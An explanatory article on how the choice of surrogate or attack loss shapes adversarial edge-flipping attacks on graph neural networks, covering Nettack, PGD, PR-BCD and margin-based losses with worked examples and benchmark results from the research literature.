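# Choice of surrogate loss in adversarial attacks on graph neural networks

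## What is a surrogate loss, and why does an attacker need one?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data made up of nodes joined by edges, such as papers linked by citations or accounts linked by friendships. An adversarial attack on a GNN is a small, deliberate change to the graph, usually a few added or deleted edges, that makes the model give wrong answers. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) give the example of a fraudster who fakes connections to high-credit customers to evade a fraud-detection model.

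To decide which edges to change, an attacker needs a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. The count of misclassified nodes is nearly useless as a guide, so attackers optimise another quantity in its place, called a surrogate loss. (A "loss" is a numerical measure of error, which training lowers and an attacker raises.) *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) found that the common surrogates suit attacks on a whole graph badly, and that better ones could double the strength of an attack. The choice of surrogate matters as much to people who test defences as it does to attackers, since surviving a badly aimed attack is little evidence that a defence works.

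### Node classification and the GCN

The standard task is node classification. The data consist of an adjacency matrix $A$ and a feature matrix $X$ with one row per node. The entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if nodes $u$ and $v$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. Every node belongs to a class, but the training data include the classes of only a few nodes, and the model predicts the rest.

Cora, a citation network often used as a test graph, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven topics, and each paper's features record which words it contains. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled papers per topic, or 140 papers in total, about 5% of the graph. On Pubmed, a larger citation network, they used 60 labels for 19,717 papers. The unlabelled papers are still part of training, because $X$ and $A$ include their words and citations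 and only their topics are hidden. This is called transductive learning.

Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the usual victim in this literature. With two layers it reads

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

Adding the identity matrix $I$ links each node to itself, and $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of the degrees that result. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ then replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows, where the link between $u$ and $v$ carries weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second multiplication by $\hat{A}$ brings in nodes two steps away. Softmax turns the final scores, or logits, into probabilities, so $Z_{vc}$ is the model's probability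 that node $v$ belongs to class $c$. Training chooses the weight matrices $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ to minimise the cross-entropy over the labelled nodes $\mathcal{V}_L$,

$$-\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}_L} \ln Z_{v,y_v},$$

where $y_v$ is the true class of $v$. The penalty is large when the model gives the right class a low probability.

This averaging helps because linked nodes tend to share a class, a tendency known as homophily. It also makes the model vulnerable, because changing any edge alters $\hat{A}$, which appears twice in the formula. An attacker can therefore shift a node's prediction without changing that node's features or edges.

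### What the attacker may change and know

An evasion attack alters the graph after the victim model is trained, while a poisoning attack alters it beforehand, so the victim trains on the corrupted graph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, argue that poisoning is more realistic for node classification, because in the transductive setting the operator retrains on the current graph.

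A local attack aims at one node. The attacker may edit that node's own edges (a direct attack) or only those of other nodes nearby (an influencer attack). A global attack uses one shared budget to lower accuracy across many nodes. Papers often call local attacks "targeted" and global ones "untargeted".

The attacker may add or delete at most $\Delta$ edges. Papers usually write this budget as $\|\tilde{A} - A\|_0 \le \Delta$, where $\tilde{A}$ is the altered adjacency matrix and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the changed entries. An undirected edge fills two entries, so the strict bound is $2\Delta$. Some attacks also limit how detectable the changes are, for example by requiring that the distribution of node degrees stay nearly the same.

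Jin and colleagues classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the victim model's parameters, the data and the labels. A gray-box attacker lacks the parameters but has the graph, the features and the training labels, which are enough to train their own model. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels, but may be able to query the victim for its outputs. Usage varies between papers. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) applies the term "transfer-based black-box" to gradient attacks computed on the attacker's own model, which Jin and colleagues would call gray-box if the attacker had the training labels. Two "black-box" results may therefore assume different access, which is worth checking before comparing them.

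### Why the real goal resists optimisation

For a global attack the goal is easy to write down. Let $\mathcal{V}_U$ be the unlabelled nodes and $\hat{y}_v(\tilde{A})$ the victim's prediction for node $v$ on the altered graph. The attacker wants

$$\max_{\tilde{A}:\ \|\tilde{A}-A\|_0 \le \Delta}\ \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}_U} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\hat{y}_v(\tilde{A}) \neq y_v\right].$$

The 0/1 loss counts the nodes that the model misclassifies. A node's margin $\psi_v$ is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the 0/1 loss is the number of nodes with a negative margin.

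Suppose an extra edge lowers a node's margin from 0.8 to 0.1. The node is now closer to being misclassified, but the 0/1 loss hasn't changed. This loss is flat on both sides of a jump at zero margin, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. *Cluster Attack* (2021) and Geisler and colleagues both give this as the reason for using a surrogate loss.

There are too many permitted sets of edge flips for an attacker to try them all instead of using gradients. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, and each pair is a possible flip (an insertion if the edge is absent, a deletion if it is present). There are about $5 \times 10^{30}$ ways to choose just five flips, and global attacks commonly flip 5% of the edges, which on Cora is more than 250. Geisler and colleagues note that problems of this form are often NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable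 time.

A smooth loss doesn't cure this, because the graph itself stays discrete. The usual workaround is to pretend that the entries of $A$ can take any real value, compute the derivative of the loss, and estimate the effect of a flip as

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{uv}} \cdot \Delta A_{uv}, \qquad \Delta A_{uv} = \pm 1.$$

The attacker flips the edge with the best estimate, recomputes the estimates and repeats. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) sets out this procedure for the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA), a widely used method. The estimates can be inaccurate because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, while a flip switches an edge's value between 0 and 1. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the true change in loss, the two often didn't match and sometimes had opposite signs.

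The goal above depends on the true classes $y_v$ of the unlabelled nodes, which a gray-box attacker doesn't have. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) offers two ways around this. The attacker can maximise the loss on the labelled training nodes, because a model with high training error will probably generalise badly too. (Low training error doesn't imply good generalisation, since the model may be overfitted.) Or the attacker can train a model to predict the missing classes and use these predictions as pseudo-labels. The loss is then computed on the nodes the attacker wants misclassified, but some of the pseudo-labels may be wrong. In those cases the attacker wastes effort driving the node away from a class it never belonged to, and may even correct the victim's mistake.

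### Three substitutions under one word

"Surrogate" covers several different replacements in this literature, and an attacker can make one without making the others.

Replacing the 0/1 loss with a smooth attack loss is the hardest substitution to avoid. A gradient-based attacker needs it even when they know the victim's weights and every true label, which is the white-box setting that Geisler and colleagues study. Cross-entropy is the default, though in global attacks it can waste budget on nodes the model already misclassifies.

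An attacker who can't see the victim's parameters also needs a surrogate model, a network trained on the available data in the hope that edits that degrade its performance will also degrade the victim's. How much this weakens the attack depends on how different the two models are. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), a large re-evaluation of attacks, tested PR-BCD, the scalable attack of Geisler and colleagues, with a GCN as its surrogate model. In evasion attacks on three citation graphs, PR-BCD did very well against GCN victims, but it no longer beat the simpler FGA when the victim had a different architecture.

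Finally, an attacker with few labels may replace the task itself with a proxy such as link prediction, where the model learns which edges exist and the graph provides all the training labels. However, an attack that damages performance on the proxy task may not damage classification. Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) make this objection to link reconstruction in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*. Although it includes unlabelled nodes in the surrogate model's training, its goal may not align with the victim's.

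Papers use "surrogate loss" to mean different things. Geisler and colleagues use it for a smooth replacement for the 0/1 loss. Zügner and colleagues use it for such a replacement computed on a surrogate model. Yoon and colleagues use it for the loss that trains the surrogate model, which affects the choice of edges only through that training. It is safer to use "attack loss" for the loss that ranks the edges and "surrogate training loss" for the loss that fits the attacker's model.

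### The two-level problem

Written out with a separate slot for each loss, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\tilde{A}:\ \|\tilde{A}-A\|_0 \le \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\!\left(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde{A}, X), \hat{Y}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sur}}\!\left(f_{\theta}(A', X), Y_L\right).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the surrogate model with weights $\theta$, $Y_L$ contains the known labels, and $\hat{Y}$ contains the known labels plus pseudo-labels for the other nodes. The choice of $A'$ specifies the threat model, as in the general formula of Jin and colleagues, with $A' = A$ for evasion and $A' = \tilde{A}$ for poisoning. A white-box evasion attack has no inner problem because the attacker already has the victim's weights. Many papers minimise negative cross-entropy in the outer problem instead, which is equivalent.

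Cross-entropy often serves as both $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sur}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$, which is probably why people confuse the two. But the inner line minimizes the loss on the labelled nodes by changing the weights, while the outer line maximizes it on the attacker's target nodes by changing the edges. The attacker can also change either loss alone. For example, Yoon and colleagues add a contrastive term to $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sur}}$ and leave $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$ unchanged.

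Poisoning makes the problem much harder because every candidate flip changes $\theta^*$. Exact evaluation would require retraining the model once per candidate, or 3.7 million times to choose the first edge on Cora. Zügner and Günnemann avoid this by differentiating through the training run to get a meta-gradient. The previous attack used a cruder method, training the surrogate model once on the clean graph and then freezing it.

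### Nettack: one node, one margin

That earlier attack is Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues published in 2018 as the first study of adversarial attacks on graphs with node features. It is a local attack that can edit both features and edges, though edge edits are more effective.

Its surrogate model is a GCN without the ReLU. Once the nonlinearity is gone, the two weight matrices multiply into a single matrix $W$ and the logits become $\hat{A}^2 X W$. Softmax can go too, because Nettack looks only at the difference between two log-probabilities for the same node, and the normalising term cancels. For a target $v_0$ whose original class is $c_{\mathrm{old}}$, the attack loss is

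$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq c_{\mathrm{old}}} \left[\hat{A}^2 X W\right]_{v_0 c} - \left[\hat{A}^2 X W\right]_{v_0 c_{\mathrm{old}}}.$$

This is the margin with its sign reversed, so a positive value means the surrogate model now misclassifies the target. Nettack scores each permitted flip by the value $\mathcal{L}_s$ would have afterwards, makes the highest-scoring flip, and repeats until the budget runs out.

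A toy example shows how a graded score guides the attack. Suppose the target node has a single neighbour, and $XW$ gives both nodes a score of 1 for class red and 0 for class blue. A few isolated nodes elsewhere in the graph score 0 for red and 1 for blue. On the clean graph $\mathcal{L}_s = -1$, and deleting the target's one edge leaves it unchanged. Adding an edge to a blue node raises it to about $-0.44$, so Nettack (stealth rules aside) inserts that edge. A second blue neighbour raises it to $-0.17$ and a third to $+0.003$, at which point the surrogate model classifies the target as blue. The 0/1 loss after each of these insertions would be 0, 0 and 1, so it would not have led a greedy search to make the first one. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) reports that real attacks also concentrate on links between dissimilar nodes.

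Nettack computes these scores exactly, without differentiating with respect to the edges. This is feasible because the problem is small. In a direct attack every candidate edge touches the target, which leaves 2,809 candidates on a graph of 2,810 nodes. With $W$ frozen, $XW$ is constant, and only the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ matters. That row is zero for nodes more than two steps from the target, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each of its entries in constant time. The scores are exact only for the frozen linear model, and whether a retrained, nonlinear victim model responds the same way has to be tested empirically.

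Nettack mostly worked in the 2018 experiments. Each attack had a budget of the target's degree plus two, and the victim was retrained on the altered graph. Each run had 40 targets: the ten correctly classified nodes with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and 20 chosen at random. On Cora, Nettack cut the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1%. Random edges to nodes of other classes left 61% correct, and the influencer version of Nettack left 67%. A gradient-based baseline left 3% correct on Cora but 41% on Polblogs, a network of political blogs, where Nettack left 6%.

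Later work has narrowed that result. Ngo and colleagues reran seven attacks in more than 453,000 experiments, with budgets of one to five edges and tuned victim models. Nettack still led on homophilic graphs, with an average rank of 1.64. On heterophilic graphs, where linked nodes tend to differ in class, it fell to second from last, with an average rank of 5.48, while FGA, which uses rough first-order estimates, ranked first. On the heterophilic graph Chameleon, flipping a single edge after training made a GCN misclassify 3% of targets when Nettack chose the edge and 62% when FGA did. Because the benchmark ranks whole attacks, the ranks alone can't show whether Nettack's drop comes from its linear model, its margin loss or its stealth rules.

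Ngo and colleagues also object to the choice of targets, which most later papers copied, because it ignores degree. High-degree nodes are hard to attack, and their misclassification rates on undefended models ranged from only 5% to 28% across the attacks. In the 2018 results, by contrast, just 5% of targets with degree 100 or more were still classified correctly after Nettack. Different budgets probably explain much of that gap. A budget of degree plus two gives the attacker over a hundred flips on such a node, while the 2026 benchmark allowed at most five.

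## Which classification loss should the attacker optimise?

An attacker with one target never has to decide which node to work on. Nettack puts its whole budget into a single node, and there the exact shape of the loss hardly matters. Any loss that depends only on that node's margin, and rises as the margin falls, multiplies every edge's gradient by the same positive number, so the ranking of the edges stays the same. A global attacker has one budget for thousands of nodes and needs some way of sharing it out. That is what the loss is for, as the chain rule shows:

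$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{uw}} = \sum_{v}\sum_{c}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{vc}}\cdot\frac{\partial z_{vc}}{\partial A_{uw}}.$$

Here $z_{vc}$ is the model's logit for class $c$ at node $v$. The factor $\partial z_{vc}/\partial A_{uw}$ measures how much the edge between $u$ and $w$ changes that logit, which depends on the graph and the model. The factor $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial z_{vc}$ comes from the loss and acts as a weight on node $v$, so the choice of attack loss determines how much weight each node gets. Geisler and colleagues use a plain margin loss for local attacks and other losses only for global ones.

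### Four losses and three nodes

Let $p_{v,y_v}$ be the model's probability for the true class of node $v$, and let $m_v = z_{v,y_v} - \max_{c \neq y_v} z_{vc}$ be its margin in logits. Let $\mathcal{V}^+$ be the set of nodes that the model currently classifies correctly. The attacker maximises one of these:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cross-entropy:}\quad & -\ln p_{v,y_v} \\
\text{Carlini-Wagner:}\quad & \min(-m_v,\ 0) \\
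\text{masked cross-entropy:}\quad & \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}^+|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}^+} -\ln p_{v,y_v} \\
\text{tanh margin:}\quad & \tanh(-m_v)
\end{aligned}$$

Masked cross-entropy is already an average over nodes. The attacker averages the other three over all the nodes under attack.

Cross-entropy is the ordinary training loss, which the attacker maximises. The Carlini-Wagner loss comes from a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner on attacking neural networks. It is the negative margin capped at zero, so a node adds nothing more once the model misclassifies it. Without the cap, it would be Nettack's score. Geisler and colleagues proposed masked cross-entropy, which leaves out nodes that the model already misclassifies, and the tanh margin, which passes the negative margin through the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

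Suppose a model classifies three nodes into two classes. It misclassifies one node, with a logit margin $m$ of −2. It classifies the other two correctly, a fragile node with a margin of 0.2 and a confident node with a margin of 3. The weight on each node is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the node's correct-class logit, which is $1/(1+e^{m})$ for cross-entropy and $1-\tanh^2(m)$ for the tanh margin.

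| Attack loss | Misclassified node (−2) | Fragile node (0.2) | Confident node (3) | Node attacked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.05 | misclassified |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 | tie between fragile and confident |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | fragile |
| Tanh margin | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.01 | fragile |

The masked cross-entropy row omits the averaging factor $1/|\mathcal{V}^+|$, which is one half here. This factor scales both correctly classified nodes equally, so it doesn't affect their order.

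Suppose the attacker now has three flips, each of which lowers the correct-class logit of one chosen node by 0.5 and changes nothing else. Under cross-entropy, the attacker uses the first flip on the misclassified node, whose margin falls to −2.5. That node's weight then rises from 0.88 to 0.92, so the attacker uses the second and third flips on it too. The loss rises with each flip, but the number of errors stays at one.

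Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, which makes the problem worse on a large graph. Lowering that one node's margin from −2 to −10 adds about 7.9 to the total loss, while lowering the fragile node's margin from 0.2 to −0.3, which causes a new error, adds about 0.26. An attacker who considers only the loss would therefore value further damage to an already misclassified node as highly as about 31 new errors.

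The Carlini-Wagner loss gives no weight to the misclassified node and equal weight to the other two. If the attacker breaks the tie by choosing the confident node, it would need seven flips to change that node's predicted class, and three flips would leave the prediction unchanged.

With masked cross-entropy, the attacker uses the first flip on the fragile node, which becomes misclassified, and the other two on the confident node, where they are too few to change the prediction. With the tanh margin, the attacker uses all three on the fragile node, because after the first flip its margin is −0.3 but its weight is still 0.92. Both losses produce one new error. If there were another fragile node with a margin of, say, 0.4, the attacker would need two flips to get both fragile nodes misclassified with masked cross-entropy, but three with the tanh margin, because one would go to pushing the first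 node further past the boundary. That extra flip seems wasted here, but it is useful when the attacker can't make each flip permanent.

### The two conditions and what they guarantee

Geisler and colleagues set two conditions for a global attack loss $\mathcal{L}'$. They measure the margin $\psi$ in probabilities, so it runs from −1 to 1, but it has the same sign as the logit margin. The conditions are

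$$\text{(I)}\quad \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}'}{\partial z_{y}}\right|_{\psi<0} = 0, \qquad\qquad \text{(II)}\quad \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}'}{\partial z_{y}}\right|_{\psi_0} < \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}'}{\partial z_{y}}\right|_{\psi_1} \ \text{ for any } 0<\psi_0<\psi_1,$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class. These derivatives are negative when a lower correct-class logit raises the attack loss, so the smaller derivative means the larger weight. Condition I puts no weight on a node that the model already misclassifies. Condition II gives more weight to a correctly classified node the closer it lies to the decision boundary.

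Their Proposition 1 states that if the loss meets both conditions and two assumptions hold, an attacker who takes the nodes in order of this derivative until the budget runs out will cause as many errors as the budget allows, which is the global optimum of the 0/1 loss.

The first assumption is that the attacked nodes are independent, in the sense that their receptive fields don't overlap. A node's receptive field is the part of the graph that can influence its prediction, which for a two-layer GCN is everything within two steps. The second assumption is that the number of flips needed to change a node's prediction, $\Delta_v$, depends only on the size of its margin, with $\Delta_v = g(|\psi_v|)$ for an increasing function $g$.

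The proof is a swap argument. Suppose an optimal plan includes a node with a large margin but omits one with a smaller margin. Misclassifying the omitted node uses no more of the budget, by the second assumption, and swapping the two doesn't affect other nodes, by the first. The swapped plan therefore produces at least as many errors within the same budget. Repeating such swaps leads to the plan that attacks nodes in order of increasing margin, starting with those closest to the decision boundary.

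The theorem is fairly modest because its assumptions remove everything that makes the original problem hard. All nodes count equally, so the best strategy is to start with those that take the fewest changes to misclassify. But the theorem gives a reason to distrust two popular losses. Cross-entropy breaks condition I and, in the worst case, spends the whole budget on nodes that were already misclassified. The Carlini-Wagner loss breaks condition II and, in the worst case, spends it all on confidently classified nodes without changing any of their predictions.

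Masked cross-entropy meets both conditions when there are two classes. With more classes it meets condition II only approximately, because its weight, one minus the probability of the correct class, no longer determines the margin. Suppose the model gives one node probabilities of 0.50, 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02, and another 0.34, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.22, with the correct class first. The first node has a margin of 0.05 and a weight of 0.50. The second has a margin of 0.12, so it is further from the boundary, yet its weight is 0.66. The tanh margin avoids this problem because it depends only on the logit margin, but it meets condition I only approximately, as the 0.07 in the table shows.

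### Where the assumptions break down

Receptive fields overlap in most real attacks. Flipping an undirected edge changes the neighbourhoods of both its endpoints, and a two-layer GCN also carries the change to their neighbours. A flip that barely affects the node closest to the decision boundary may push several slightly more distant nodes across it at once, in which case attacking the closest nodes first is no longer optimal. Geisler and colleagues defend the assumption that receptive fields do not overlap for large graphs and small budgets, where each receptive field is a tiny part of the graph. The assumption is much harder to defend for a 10% budget on a graph of a few thousand nodes.

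The second assumption does not account for degree. One new neighbour makes a large difference to a node with two neighbours and almost none to a node with a hundred, whatever their margins. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, for example, all the attacks struggled to change the predictions for high-degree targets. The attacker loses the guarantee when this assumption fails, but the attack may still work because the factor $\partial z_{vc}/\partial A_{uw}$ in the chain rule still reflects how hard each node is to move.

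Geisler and colleagues also prove a weaker version, in which the number of flips needed to misclassify a node only has to increase with its margin on average, and the attacker keeps targeting each chosen node until it is misclassified. The attack then maximises the expected number of errors. They checked the assumption about flips with a two-layer GCN on Cora ML, a version of Cora with about 2,800 nodes. A single flip was always enough for the 22.9% of nodes with the lowest margins, or roughly 640 nodes, so the assumption holds well for a small budget. The precise order among those nodes therefore makes no difference, and the attacker mainly needs to avoid using flips on other nodes.

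### When the loss rises and accuracy stays put

Overlap can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) studies an attacker who sees neither the model's parameters nor its predictions. The attacker can alter the features of only 1% of the nodes, and cannot alter the best-connected ones. The attacker does not change any edges, so the problem is mostly choosing the right nodes.

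Their first solution uses random walks. Let $M$ be the matrix of probabilities for a walker who, at each step, either stays put or moves to a neighbour, with all these options equally likely. Node $i$ gets the score

$$I_i = \sum_{j} \left[M^L\right]_{ji},$$

which adds up the probabilities that walks of $L$ steps from every node in the graph end at $i$. Under some assumptions about the GCN and the distribution of labels, Ma and colleagues prove that the expected first-order rise in the loss from altering node $i$ is proportional to this score. The loss in their proof is the plain negative margin without a ceiling. They call it the Carlini-Wagner loss, so the name covers two different functions in this literature.

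They tested the score on Citeseer, another citation network, by adding the same vector to the features of every chosen node and gradually increasing its size. Cross-entropy on the test nodes rose almost linearly, but the drop in accuracy soon levelled off.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to diminishing returns. Nodes with high scores tend to influence the same targets, and once the model misclassifies those targets, further changes raise the loss without adding errors. They therefore pick nodes one at a time. After each pick, they rule out the node's immediate neighbours and stop scoring targets that the pick has probably already caused the model to misclassify. In the Citeseer experiment, this corrected attack raised the loss less than any rival method but lowered accuracy the most at larger perturbations.

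The perturbation was fixed, and the attacker could not choose the 10% of nodes with the highest degree. Choosing nodes by the original score cut a GCN's accuracy on Citeseer from 75.1% to 69.9%. Random choice cut it to 71.3%, and the corrected score to 65.1%. On one version of JK-Net, a deeper network with seven layers, the original score and random choice both cut accuracy to 60.8%, while the corrected score cut it to 46.6%. Ranking these attacks by the loss they cause would have put the corrected score last, although it reduced accuracy the most.

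Geisler and colleagues consider this finding largely unrelated to their own. Ma and colleagues change features, fix the number of attacked nodes in advance and ask how to spread them over the graph. Geisler and colleagues describe edge flips wasted on nodes that were misclassified before the attack began. They are right that the causes differ, and a better loss alone would not spread out a set of nodes that the attacker picks all at once. But in both cases the loss keeps growing after a node is misclassified. A bounded loss, such as the tanh margin, would at least have levelled off along with the errors.

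### Projected gradient descent and the trouble with masking

The greedy attacks described so far flip whole edges and rarely reverse a flip. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Kaidi Xu and colleagues adapted to graph edges in 2019, adjusts all the candidate flips together. It assigns each candidate a probability of being part of the final attack. During the search, the model runs on a graph with fractional edge weights. For example, a flip probability of 0.3 gives a missing edge a weight of 0.3 and an existing edge a weight of 0.7.

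Geisler and colleagues write each round, or epoch, as

$$\mathbf{p}_t = \Pi_{[0,1]}\!\left(\mathbf{p}_{t-1} + \alpha_t \nabla \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{p}_{t-1}) - \eta_t \mathbf{1}\right).$$

The gradient term raises the probability of flips that increase the loss, with step size $\alpha_t$. If the probabilities then add up to more than the budget $\Delta$, the attacker subtracts the same amount $\eta_t$ from each to bring the total back to $\Delta$. The operation $\Pi_{[0,1]}$ sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. After the last epoch, the attacker must turn the probabilities into whole flips. Geisler and colleagues first try the $\Delta$ most probable flips, then draw random sets according to the probabilities and discard any that exceed the budget.

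Masked cross-entropy does well in greedy attacks, but with PGD it hardly improved on cross-entropy, largely because PGD subtracts $\eta_t$ from the edge weights in every epoch. Suppose the model misclassifies a node as long as one added edge has a weight above 0.5, and the attack has raised that weight to 0.6. The node is now outside the mask, so it no longer contributes a gradient that would keep the weight up, but the subtraction continues. If $\eta_t$ is 0.02, the weight falls to 0.48 after six epochs and the model classifies the node correctly again. The node then re-enters the mask, the edge regains weight, and the cycle repeats. When the search ends, some nodes will be in the correctly classified part of this cycle. The Carlini-Wagner loss has the same defect, since its gradient is also zero for misclassified nodes. Greedy attacks avoid the problem because they have no subtraction step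 and a flipped edge normally stays flipped.

Condition I is therefore too strict for PGD. Geisler and colleagues replace the two conditions with a second pair, which allows the attacker to push a node some way past the boundary:

- (A) The loss approaches a finite limit as $\psi \to -1$.
- (B) The weight is largest near the boundary and shrinks with distance on both sides, without reaching zero.

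Cross-entropy fails (A) because it grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. The tanh margin meets both. In the example above, a node with a logit margin of −0.3 keeps a weight of 0.92, which helps the responsible edge withstand the subtraction. At −2 the weight falls to 0.07, and most of the budget can go elsewhere.

The tanh margin can also be read as a smoothed count of errors. For each node $v$, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\tanh m_v)$ is close to 0 if the node is confidently correct and close to 1 if it is confidently wrong. It changes smoothly in between, which gives it a gradient. This is why the loss and the number of errors tend to move together.

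### What happened on PubMed and the other test graphs

Geisler and colleagues tested these predictions in 2021 with white-box attacks on trained models. They first examined how the attack used its budget on PubMed, where it could change 1% of the edges. They used a single-layer GCN with directed edges, so that each changed edge affected exactly one node and they could tell which node was targeted. With cross-entropy, much of the budget went to nodes the model already misclassified, whereas with the tanh margin it went mainly to nodes near the decision boundary.

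They repeated the analysis on three more citation graphs, with budgets of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Cross-entropy mostly picked nodes with negative margins. On Citeseer it concentrated so heavily on nodes with a margin of −1 that the software couldn't fit a smooth curve to the distribution. The Carlini-Wagner loss picked correctly classified nodes roughly in proportion to how common they were at each margin, as expected from a loss that weights them all equally.

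In PGD attacks on PubMed, cross-entropy loss rose steadily, but accuracy fell only in the first epochs and then recovered almost to its starting point, staying between roughly 68% and 70%. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, accuracy began to oscillate around 70% after about 25 epochs. The tanh margin reduced it to about 60%. The pattern was similar but weaker for GCNs with two or three layers on undirected graphs, the more usual setting. Geisler and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to undirected edges, which always affect two nodes, and to the extra layers, which spread each change more widely.

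For a greedy attack on PubMed, they report that masked cross-entropy lowered accuracy by twice as much as cross-entropy did. Elsewhere in the paper they put the gain at more than 200%, which would mean more than three times as much. Their detailed results for Cora ML support the lower figure. With a 10% budget, cross-entropy lowered the accuracy of an ordinary GCN from 82.7% to 73.6%, a drop of 9.1 points, and masked cross-entropy lowered it to 64.1%, a drop of 18.6 points.

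The next table gives accuracy on Cora ML and Citeseer after an attack on 10% of the edges. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack loss | Cora ML, greedy | Cora ML, PGD | Citeseer, greedy | Citeseer, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| Plain margin (no ceiling) | 69.6% | 73.3% | 60.0% | 63.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70.9% | 75.1% | 60.2% | 65.4% |
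| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% | 57.4% | 64.1% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% | 56.9% | 59.4% |

The tanh margin is the safest choice. It clearly performs best under PGD and is within about a point of masked cross-entropy in the greedy attacks. Masked cross-entropy loses nearly all of its advantage under PGD, and on Cora ML it does slightly worse than cross-entropy. Geisler and colleagues chose masked cross-entropy for greedy attacks and the tanh margin for the other attacks.

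The conditions are less useful for ranking the weaker losses. The plain margin violates conditions I and II, while the Carlini-Wagner loss violates only II, yet the plain margin is stronger in every column. Under PGD, this fits the explanation based on oscillating nodes, because the plain margin never gives a node zero weight. The small gap between the two losses under the greedy attacks needs a different explanation.

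### Large budgets and defended models

The advantage of targeting nodes near the decision boundary shrinks as the budget grows. Once those nodes are misclassified, the attacker has to target nodes that the model classifies confidently, and the tanh margin gives those almost no weight. Geisler and colleagues also tested an "ELU margin", which gives every correctly classified node full weight, like the Carlini-Wagner loss, but reduces the weight gradually after a node is misclassified. On a citation graph with about 169,000 nodes, it did slightly better than the tanh margin once the budget exceeded 7.5% of the edges. Only 29% of the nodes were under attack in that experiment, but the budget was a percentage of all the edges, so each attacked node had about four times the usual share. Geisler and colleagues regard budgets above 25% as unrealistic for most applications.

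A more awkward exception is that cross-entropy can beat the tanh margin when the model has a defence. The Soft Median, which the same paper introduces, replaces the GCN's sum over neighbours with an average that gives less weight to neighbours far from the median. Geisler and colleagues computed attacks on an ordinary GCN and then applied the altered Cora ML graphs to a model with this defence. With PGD and a 10% budget, the model's accuracy was 75.8% under the tanh margin and 74.5% under cross-entropy. With a 25% budget, it was 71.6% and 68.4%. The tanh margin was still slightly stronger in greedy attacks.

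They treat such cases as a few exceptions to a general result. But the exceptions occur on the models whose robustness a tester wants to measure. One possible reason is that the defended model may correctly classify some nodes that the ordinary GCN gets wrong, so flips that seem wasted on the GCN can still lower the defended model's accuracy. An attack can only show that accuracy falls at least this far, so a tester who uses only the tanh margin on a surrogate model may overestimate the defence. Running the attack with cross-entropy as well takes little extra work.

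### PGD on graphs too large for it

PGD stores a probability for every pair of nodes. PubMed has nearly 200 million pairs, and an attack that represents them all needs about 20 GB of memory. This is infeasible for a graph with millions of nodes.

Geisler and colleagues' solution is projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which Ngo and colleagues later included in their benchmark. It keeps only a random block of candidate flips in memory and runs the PGD update on that block. After each epoch, the attacker discards candidates whose probability has fallen to zero and draws new ones at random. If more than half of the block still has positive probability, the attacker replaces the half with the lowest probabilities. After a set number of epochs, the attacker stops resampling and fine-tunes the candidates that remain. Memory use depends on the block size, which must exceed the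 budget but can be far smaller than the number of node pairs.

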